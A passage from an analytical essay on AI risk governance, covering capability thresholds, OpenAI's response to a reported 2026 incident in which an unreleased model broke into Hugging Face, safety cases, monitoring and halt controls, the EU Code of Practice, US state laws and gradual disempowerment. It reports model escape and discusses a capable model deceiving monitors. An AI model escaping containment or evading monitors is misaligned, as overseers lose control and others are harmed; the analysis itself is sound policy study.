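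10,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.0001.

If 100 million people can use it, the expected number is 1. The model has reached the same capability threshold in both cases, but the expected harm differs by a factor of 10,000. A weaker model with many users could also be more dangerous than a stronger one with few.

OpenAI addresses part of this objection when it chooses safeguards, because the Safety Advisory Group considers who will have access and how harm could still occur. But it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without giving a number. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the threat model supplies the scenario *s* and the definition of severe harm gives a minimum for *x*, but nobody has to state *p*. Two companies could therefore get the same test results, follow the same written rule and accept risks that differ a hundredfold.

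Ability is also harder to measure than the argument for capability thresholds implies. METR's example presumes that a model has reached the biological threshold if it matches the three 2025 models on benchmarks, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise. Active Site's trial has since found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. A company could reasonably keep or drop the presumption, depending on how cautious it is.

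Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can work together. A government or company could first decide how much risk to tolerate, then use a causal model to estimate the capability level at which a planned release would exceed it. SaferAI's curves, which link benchmark scores to estimated damage, are suited to this. The resulting capability threshold would inherit the causal model's uncertainty. But outsiders could see how much risk the company meant to accept, and could argue for a lower capability threshold if new evidence raised the risk estimate. Developers could still use ordinary capability tests from day to day.

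### The first Critical model

In 2025, OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before it had one. During testing in the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then decided on 7 August that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced a revision of the framework eleven days later.

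OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems and added monitors that examine a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

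OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some Astra training continued in August under the strictest security rules, while many other tasks remained paused. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether those rules counted as adequate, and OpenAI had not set a standard for Critical safeguards in the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. By November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* listed Critical cybersecurity ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

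A threshold did change what a company spent and how fast it moved, which is good evidence that thresholds can influence developers. But when safeguards depend on a model's measured ability, an underestimate can leave it with too few safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence of this weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the escaped model had no monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

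### From thresholds to safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described in November safety reviews that a model and its safeguards must pass before employees use it and again before public release.

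Requiring full safety cases would shift the burden of proof to developers. Under a threshold policy, a model can proceed with ordinary safeguards if testers find no dangerous ability. A safety case requires the developer to give positive reasons for believing the model is safe, so a weak test that finds nothing is not enough. OpenAI's September proposal also covers training, when a powerful model can escape before anyone has considered releasing it.

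To support the claim that a model in training cannot do serious damage outside the company, a developer could argue that the model lacks the skill to break out, that it would not try, that the barriers would hold, or that monitors would stop it in time. If the model is rated Critical in cybersecurity, the developer can no longer argue that it lacks the skill and has to rely more on the other three arguments.

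EconoTimes describes some of the evidence OpenAI now collects. Teams of its models try to escape from the research environment or reach the internet, and before employees get access to a model, staff test whether monitors detect unsafe actions. A control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, but someone or something must first give that instruction. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem and gave them another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. By November, the system paused the work automatically if a research model reached the internet.

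A safety case may or may not include probabilities, but writing out the argument lets a reviewer find and challenge the assumption that the safeguards fail independently, which a list of safeguards would leave hidden. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, a model skilled enough to defeat the barriers is also good at deceiving the monitors.

Much then depends on who reviews the safety case. In METR's example, a safety case for a model that reaches the AI-research threshold needs approval from both a governance board and an outside organisation. Outside parties test OpenAI's most capable models, but under the 2025 framework the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models when they needed more time to meet its standards, which shows some willingness to accept delay. Independent approval would matter most when the evidence is ambiguous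 and a delay is expensive.

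## How laws and codes choose which risks to cover

Companies can choose which risks their own safety frameworks cover, but the EU AI Act gives them less freedom. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate those models' "systemic risks", which it defines only in general terms. Independent experts chosen by the EU's AI Office wrote a more specific list in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes one way to comply. They published three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025, and revised the list each time.

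Product safety laws in the EU usually rely on standards bodies to turn legal requirements into working rules. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, AI safety was too young a field for this approach, which would also have taken too long. Of the roughly 1,000 people who attended the first meeting on the Code, more than two thirds were academics or individual experts, and only 4% represented model developers. But the developers also had their own workshops, where CSIS expected the most consequential discussions to happen. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) reports that most Western developers had backed the Code by September 2025, and that only one of the largest companies had refused to sign.

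### What makes a risk systemic

Under Article 3 of the Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And the impact must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

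Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists risks that "international approaches" had already identified, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and unintended problems of control. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but do not impose duties themselves. Recital 110 also mentions harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy, which later became the centre of the dispute over the Code.

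### Four versions of the list

The first draft named six types of systemic risk, which the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises. The table tracks these six types, along with privacy, through the later versions. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
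| Cyber offence | Listed | Selected | Selected | Specified |
| CBRN | Listed | Selected | Selected | Specified |
| Loss of control | Listed | Selected, as "loss of human oversight" | Selected | Specified |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Listed | Selected | Selected | Specified |
| Discrimination | Listed | Selected, if illegal and large-scale | For "potential consideration" | Must be considered |
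| Privacy | Not among the six | Must be considered | For "potential consideration" | Must be considered |

The EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a survey about the code's first draft, asked participants what should make a risk count as systemic and which risks to add first. It limited each answer to 500 characters.

Some participants thought the drafters had started from the wrong list of risks. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) argues that the draft overlooked the most likely source of large-scale harm, the careless use of immature AI in important services. Its examples include a global outage caused by faulty AI-written code, and AI summaries that officials use to decide who gets unemployment benefits. It also points out that automated AI research is not itself a harm and could at most make other risks worse.

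The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) moved automated research into "loss of human oversight" and divided the list of risks in two. Companies would have to treat five "selected" risks as systemic. They would only have to consider "additional" risks, such as major accidents, privacy violations and sexual abuse images, when looking for other systemic risks.

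Large-scale discrimination was one of the five selected risks in this draft, although Torchio and Goodger write that the draft made it optional. The drafters had narrowed this risk to illegal discrimination that resulted from a model's tendencies, such as bias in automated decisions about large numbers of people, and excluded deliberate misuse.

The drafters also published the considerations behind their selection. Some concerned the harm itself, such as whether it would happen quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse. The practical ones required that major international documents recognise the risk, that developers be able to assess it, and that someone had shown that at least parts of it could be assessed. Like OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable, the last two favour risks that researchers already know how to test for.

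The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from the compulsory list of risks. The additional risks became "other types of risks for potential consideration". The draft also narrowed the manipulation risk, which in the second draft had included election interference and damage to public debate. The third draft focused on leading people into harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made, for example through fraud.

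The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, restored some of what the third draft had removed. Manipulation again includes changing people's beliefs, and its definition mentions democratic processes. Developers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and concentration of power.

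The final text still distinguishes between systemic risks, though more weakly than before, even though Torchio and Goodger welcome it for no longer doing so. A developer must treat the four specified risks as systemic regardless of its own view, but it can exclude discrimination from its systemic risks if its analysis concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

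The drafters said they made the cuts in the third draft to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They also thought that other rules dealt better with some of the serious risks they had removed, and named the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, as well as the AI Act's rules for finished AI systems.

A practical argument supports the first reason. The drafters expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. If small models discriminate as much as large ones, rules for so few companies will miss much of the discrimination. But one of those companies will probably be the first to build a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software.

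*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, makes the fullest case against this reading. CDT argues that the Code should consider the scale of a model's impact as well as its new abilities, because the Act describes systemic risks as growing with both capability and reach. For example, if 500 employers use hiring tools built on the same model, an applicant may face the same bias 500 times, whereas if each tool used a different model, an applicant wrongly rejected by one could try elsewhere.

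The Act's wording partly supports both sides. Under its definition, a risk can have a significant impact because of its reach, but it must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, which supports the drafters. But the definition names fundamental rights alongside public health and safety, so a harm to rights qualifies if it arises from advanced capabilities.

CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. This suggests that a model's bias can grow with its size. Smaller models can be prejudiced too, so the research does not establish that the problem is specific to the most advanced models.

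The drafters' test is also hard to apply consistently. Weaker models can help criminals write fraudulent emails and teach novices some biology, but cyber offence and biological weapons are on the list because advanced models are expected to make those dangers much worse. If "specific" means "much worse in advanced models", researchers could test whether discrimination meets the same standard by comparing models of different sizes. They would need to measure both how often each model shows bias and how many people that bias affects.

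CDT's reply to the drafters' second reason is stronger. The EU's platform law requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a model developer may run neither. The digital markets law applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to rights. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage such risks, but only those they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model can test the tool for bias, but it usually can't retrain the model.

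The legislators who had negotiated the Act also objected. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible European Commission vice-president, they wrote that voluntary treatment of rights risks "was never the intention" of the final negotiations. Their account is good evidence of what they intended, though a court would start with the Act's text.

Fortune (2025) reported that American AI companies had stepped up their lobbying, and that the legislators feared the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve industry associations were also dissatisfied with the third draft, which they called an encouraging but insufficient step, and wanted fewer reporting duties. Lobbying may have influenced the result, but its timing alone can't establish that. The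 drafters' legal argument would need an answer even if no company had lobbied for it.

The Code's final text is a reasonable compromise on the search for risks, because developers can no longer leave out discrimination. It does less to settle the dispute about specificity, since specificity remains an essential characteristic of a systemic risk and each developer applies that test to its own model.

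### What a developer then has to do

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is preparing to release a new model. The company starts with the four specified risks and lists others, using past incidents, information about similar models and any warnings from the AI Office or its Scientific Panel. It keeps those that meet the definition of a systemic risk. For every remaining risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

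Next, the company analyses each risk. It gathers outside evidence, such as forecasts and interviews with experts, then tests the model and works out how it could lead to the harm. Finally, it estimates the harm's probability and severity. The Code allows the company to express this estimate as a probability distribution, a label such as "moderate", or a square on a risk matrix. A company can therefore comply without producing a figure that can be compared with another company's, and a risk matrix may rank the risks in the wrong order.

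The company then judges whether each risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, it can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get around the safeguards.

If any risk is unacceptable, the company must not proceed. It can withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, or both, and it then repeats the process from the beginning. Even if each risk is acceptable on its own, the company must find the overall systemic risk acceptable. The Code gives no method for combining the risks, although a loss of control that leads to a cyberattack could count under two of the four headings.

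The Code also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. The second draft would have required companies to define a tier of unacceptable risk for each identified risk and, where possible, to use a scale that allowed comparison between companies. The final rules on acceptance include neither requirement. A company only has to justify its criteria to the AI Office, so the accepted levels of risk could differ as widely as under the companies' own frameworks.

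Several provisions limit this freedom. The company must send the AI Office a report on the model and its reasons for proceeding. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. These checks help, but an evaluator who finds that a model is good at hacking still has to use the company's tiers to decide whether that is acceptable.

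The reporting deadlines for serious incidents also rank harms, but by urgency rather than severity. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Early warning is especially valuable when a power grid is failing or a model has been stolen, because the damage can grow every hour. A developer may leave rights harms out of its risk assessment if it finds that they are not specific to advanced capabilities, but they are still reportable incidents.

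### Computing power as a stand-in for risk

These duties apply only to sufficiently advanced models, so regulators need a way to identify them. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as multiplications). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above this threshold.

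For a typical language model, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

just below the threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test. Models trained with more computing power have also tended to be more capable, so the threshold is a cheap way to decide which ones deserve closer attention. It was never a measure of harm. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power could have different data, safeguards and users.

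As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross the threshold with models that are far from the most advanced. In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs and vice-chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, although they had written the rules for a handful of companies. An office that supervised all of those models equally would spend most of its time on the less capable ones.

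Better training methods cause the opposite problem. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations today, and improvements cut that number to a third each year. In a year, a developer could produce the same ability with about 7 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the threshold. Letting a finished model work longer on each problem can also raise its abilities without adding to the training total.

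Raising the threshold would fix the first problem and worsen the second. The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The chairs and vice-chairs suggested updating the threshold, letting developers contest the presumption quickly, and also considering measures of capability. A sensible arrangement would select models for testing based on computing power, then assign duties based on the test results.

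Another difficulty is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Suppose a leading model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and dozens of better models appear over the next two years. On a strict reading, the first model may no longer have high-impact capabilities, even though its advice is as dangerous as before. A fixed standard of dangerous ability would cover both the old model and the newer ones.

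### Catastrophe in US state law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Unlike the EU Code, it puts numbers on the harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

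- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature originally set a higher threshold in its RAISE Act of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A 2026 amendment aligned the definition with California's, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

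| | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | No number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| CBRN weapons | Covered | Covered if the model gives expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | Covered if large-scale and sophisticated | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Covered | Covered if the model evades control |
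| Manipulation | Covered | No separate pathway |
| Slow, cumulative harm | Possible | Excluded by the single-incident rule |

The state thresholds are far lower than those in the Delphi study, where a catastrophe began at a million deaths or $100 billion. A high estimate of "catastrophic risk" under California law could therefore be compatible with a low estimate in the Delphi study. The states' death and dollar thresholds are also more consistent with each other than the study's are. If preventing a death is worth about $10 million, $1 billion corresponds to 100 deaths, only twice the threshold of 50.

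The pathways a law or code lists can matter more than its limits. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to plan every stage of an attack that shuts down several hospitals and kills 60 people, with a gang member approving each step. The attack would probably count as cyber offence under the EU Code. It would not fit California's cyber pathway, because people supervised the model throughout, but the same attack by an agent acting on its own would. Yet LEAP's forecasters expected cyberattacks to be one of the most likely causes of a major AI disaster, and they did not indicate that attackers would leave the model unsupervised.

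The single-incident rule has a clearer justification. Investigators can usually date an explosion or an outbreak and trace it to particular failures, and a company can report it. It would be much harder to decide when a gradual loss of human influence became a catastrophe. But the rule excludes gradual harms, however large they become.

California and New York also use computing power to select models, but their threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's presumptive threshold. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This revenue test spares universities and small firms the expense of compliance, but it also gives a small company with an unusually dangerous model fewer duties than a large company with a safer one.

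### The White House accord and China's framework

In September 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its first deadlines concern how companies organise themselves. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Such measures can help with any risk, even an unlisted one. But auditors need a standard to check companies against, so officials may still have to choose which risks to cover when they write the minimum standards.

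China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers a wider range of risks than the EU Code's specified risks or the state laws. It groups risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society. These include loss of human control, the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, disruption of employment, and emotional dependence on human-like chatbots. The three lists overlap most on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and least on social harms.

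### Did research shape the lists?

A law or code can list the same risks as a research ranking without being based on it. The Code's four specified risks resemble several entries near the top of the Delphi ranking, but the ranking can't have influenced the Code, because the Delphi panel first answered its questions in September 2025, two months after the final Code appeared. The influence could have run the other way, if the Code made some risks more prominent in the experts' minds.

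*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* appeared early enough that it could have influenced the Code. It presents its 13 categories as a contribution to the EU's work, which shows what the researchers hoped for but not whether the drafters used the paper. Both the paper and the Code separate risks from their sources, but a simpler explanation for this similarity is that the AI Act already called for a list of systemic risks "including their sources". The Code also has only four specified risks, far fewer than the paper's 13 categories.

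The drafters' own documents provide better evidence. The second draft of the Code cites the interim International AI Safety Report and sources from the G7, the UN and the OECD, which the drafters used to check whether a risk was widely recognised. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the Safety Report and the Code's working group on technical safeguards, so research could also influence the drafting directly.

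Companies' safety frameworks also had a documented influence. The chairs explained with the third draft that they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by using an approach that "many companies are already using". 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from rights and technology groups, quotes this explanation. The groups object that all but one of the company frameworks the chairs cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Hugging Face had suspected a similar influence in the first draft, because large developers had already published strategies for several of the listed risks.

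Relying on company frameworks meant the rules could start working sooner, because developers already had tests for hacking and biological knowledge. It also made companies more likely to sign. But the Code's list took on some of the companies' priorities, including their preference for measurable risks, so agreement between the Code and the frameworks is weak evidence that either covers the largest risks.

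Research clearly influenced which risks the drafters considered, but there is much less evidence that estimates of the risks' relative size determined which became compulsory. The drafters explained their changes to the list by citing legal specificity, other laws and the need for flexibility, and did not give a probability for any of the risks. California's definition likewise sets a minimum size for the harm but does not rank the pathways that lead to it. Companies can use these lists to see which risks to look for, but a regulator with limited staff still has to decide which to examine first.

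## Why the largest risk is not always the first policy priority

A minister with a perfectly reliable ranking of AI risks by expected harm would still not know where to spend first. The ranking gives the size of each risk but not how much of it anyone could remove. To set priorities, the minister needs the value of each available measure, which is the risk it removes per unit of cost:

value = (risk before − risk after) / cost.

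In this invented example, one risk is ten times as large as the other but much harder to reduce.

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Yearly cost of the best measure | $500 million | $50 million |
| Share of the risk it removes | 2% | 60% |
| Expected deaths prevented per year | 200 | 600 |
| Deaths prevented per $1 million | 0.4 | 12 |

A minister with $500 million could prevent 200 deaths by spending it all on the larger of two risks. A $50 million measure against the smaller risk would prevent 600, or 30 times as many per dollar. If partial spending on the larger risk brings a proportional benefit, paying for that measure first and spending the rest on the larger risk would prevent 780 deaths. The next dollar should then probably go to the larger risk, because the cheap measure has already been paid for.

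ISO's advice to spend in proportion to expected harm would give the smaller risk about $45 million. If that bought nine tenths of the measure's benefit, the result would be nearly as good. But if the measure worked only when complete, the minister would prevent about 180 deaths instead of 780.

A policy can have drawbacks besides its financial cost. Restricting the release of models, for example, takes useful tools away from people who would never misuse them, so two officials who agree on how much risk the restriction removes may still disagree about its value.

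In a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to re-estimate each risk assuming practical mitigations, but did not include costs. Mean severity fell by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The estimated chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell by 8 percentage points, one of the four largest drops, although misalignment was not among the five most severe risks. Because each expert imagined different mitigations and none were priced, these figures cannot be used to calculate value per dollar. Saeri and colleagues add that a catastrophic risk with no effective mitigation might call for a different approach, such as restricting deployment, pausing frontier development or helping society adapt.

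### Authority, breadth and timing

A measure achieves nothing if nobody has the power to carry it out. The EU's AI Office can request documents from a model developer, but it can't set unemployment benefits or change another country's laws. In an example from MIT, a country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities but may remain at risk because other countries do not. A regulator may therefore have good reason to start with the third-largest risk if the two larger ones are outside its powers. This reason is weaker for legislators, because they can create the missing authority.

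Some measures reduce several risks at once. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so protecting its weights or filtering its output could reduce all three risks. Suppose such a safeguard costs $300 million a year and prevents 100 expected deaths from the larger risk in the table, plus 25 from each of four other risks. It prevents 0.67 deaths per $1 million across all five risks, but only 0.33 from the larger risk alone, which is fewer than the 0.4 from the existing measure. An agency with a separate team for each risk could easily reject this safeguard, because no team would see enough benefit to pay for it.

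Waiting usually brings better evidence, but it can also close an option. Once a developer has published a model's weights, for example, nobody can recall the copies. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million, and a year of research has an even chance of showing that it is unnecessary. Waiting then saves $50 million on average. But if the safeguard does turn out to be necessary, suppose there is a 10% chance that it will come too late to prevent a $2 billion loss. The expected cost of waiting is

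0.5 × 0.1 × $2 billion = $100 million,

so it is better to act now. If the chance of being too late were below 5%, it would be better to wait.

Irreversible harm deserves extra weight because society can't recover from it and do better next time. If two risks have the same expected harm this year but only one could lead to permanent disempowerment, a government should usually start with that one. An analyst whose estimate of the harm already includes the lost future should not add the extra weight.

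The fourth premise, that policy effort should follow the ranking, is therefore too strong. Effort should depend on the value of the available measures. The ranking still helps because the size of a risk limits how much any measure can reduce it. Officials can use it to rule out small risks and look harder for ways to reduce large ones. If the largest risk has no good remedy, research to find one may be the best use of funds.

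### What 24 US experts thought of the remedies

Researchers have rarely asked experts to compare policies instead of risks. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes one exception, a Delphi study at the research organisation RAND. Twenty-four US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three online rounds in January and February 2025. They considered whether each category could give developers incentives to reduce the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI.

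The experts rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and became more sceptical about feasibility by the final round. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

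"Uncertain" could describe a panel whose members have doubts or one split between supporters and opponents. A small trial of the policy might change the doubters' minds, but probably no trial would settle a disagreement over how far governments should restrict companies.

A measure's promise also depends on how well it would work and its chance of adoption. Suppose mandatory audits would reduce a risk by 10% but have a 10% chance of adoption, while voluntary standards would reduce it by 2% and have an 80% chance. The expected reductions are 1% and 1.6%, so a campaigner with limited time might choose the voluntary standards. A legislator who already has the votes for an audit law should pass it, because the 10% chance of adoption no longer applies.

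Political feasibility can also change quickly. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on states and voluntary action, and the states have since been active. But the panel considered mandatory audits one of the least promising options, and about 18 months later Illinois passed a law requiring them. The panel's doubts about feasibility are therefore a weak reason to stop working on a measure that would be effective.

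Saeri and colleagues are less hopeful about voluntary measures. They argue that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while the benefits go to everyone. They suggest regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements as ways to correct this. The two studies are compatible if binding rules would achieve more but voluntary measures are easier to introduce.

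### Risks that experts rank highly and rules leave out

Expert rankings and rules differ most on slow, structural risks, which come from how markets and institutions adopt AI. The table compares the Delphi panel's estimates, assuming practical mitigations, with the EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | EU Code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
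| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Specified | Mostly tracked |
| Environmental harm | 12% | Among examples to consider | Not tracked |
| Power centralization | 11% | Among examples to consider | Not tracked |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | Not specified | Not tracked |
| Misalignment | 9% | Specified, as loss of control | Partly tracked |

The California and New York laws leave out power centralization and unemployment too.

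The case for adding power centralization is stronger than the case for adding unemployment. Power centralization is in the Delphi panel's top five for both severity and concern, whereas unemployment is in neither. Unemployment's chance of catastrophe may also be high partly because the scale's financial threshold is easy to reach.

The largest risks are not always the first policy priority, partly because some are hard to measure. No test before release can establish how a model will affect employment or the distribution of power, but governments could measure these effects as they appear. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money these systems spend without supervision.

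Structural harm is also hard to trace to one model. Chin describes gradual loss of control as the result of many agents, with no single defining event. If 50 employers cut jobs after adopting products from five developers, no developer could work out how many of the losses its own model had caused. Yet the EU Code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a company's safety framework covers only its own models. Rules about one developer's model are poorly suited to harm that no single model causes, which is probably the best explanation for the omissions.

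Another possible explanation is that other laws already cover these risks. MIT suggests competition policy and labour protections for structural problems, and governments have long experience with both. But these laws may not be adequate for what AI could do. For example, where wage contributions fund unemployment insurance, mass automation would reduce the fund's income just as claims rose. Competition authorities can act against a company that dominates a market, but they have no obvious remedy if a government no longer needs its citizens' work.

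Companies also have an interest in leaving their own power off the risk lists they write. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker regulation, so developers and governments, the two groups that experts consider most responsible for managing the risks, could fail together. However, developers did list cyber and biological risks, whose safeguards cost them money. The independent experts who drafted the EU Code also left power concentration off its compulsory list. Company interests may have contributed, especially since the drafters borrowed from company frameworks, but power concentration could have been left off anyway because its harm is hard to trace.

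The trade publication TechTarget adds that security threats fit existing rules and that responsibility for them is easier to assign. It cites a US executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, issued after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. No comparable event is likely to draw attention to a slow change in who holds power.

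A government may well be right to leave structural risks out of a developer's duties for a single model. But it should then assign those risks to another body, such as a competition authority or a labour ministry, and give that body the data it needs to notice when they grow.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that slow changes of this kind could lead to an existential catastrophe without any AI system trying to seize power. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less visibly, because these systems need human work. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on taxpayers' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

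If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't. Employers and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the shift to AI. In the milder outcome, people become richer but steadily lose influence over what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

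Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state replaced lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. People would therefore have less leverage over the state when they needed it more. Companies enriched by AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

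Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, strengthening democratic processes, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with the profit it costs. A country that limited AI on its own could also fall behind countries that did not. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence.

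*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that responds to the paper, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own companies and other assets, and can have AI invest for them. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to avoid losing control. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders of the danger, and the leaders would be few enough to coordinate. The essay treats most of the convincing versions of the argument as cases of misalignment or of power concentrating among a few people. It guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

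This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would remain in control, but it should not reassure most citizens. If it is right, the policy gap becomes larger, because much of the danger moves from "loss of control", which the EU Code specifies, to "power concentration", which developers only have to consider.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper leaves out how people would resist. The feedback loops it describes all make the problem worse, whereas real societies also produce movements and political conflicts that slow or redirect a technology. Jedlička expects some of the greatest disruption to come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, possibly before it arrives. Such disruption would make a smooth decline less likely, though violent conflict over AI would itself be a serious risk.

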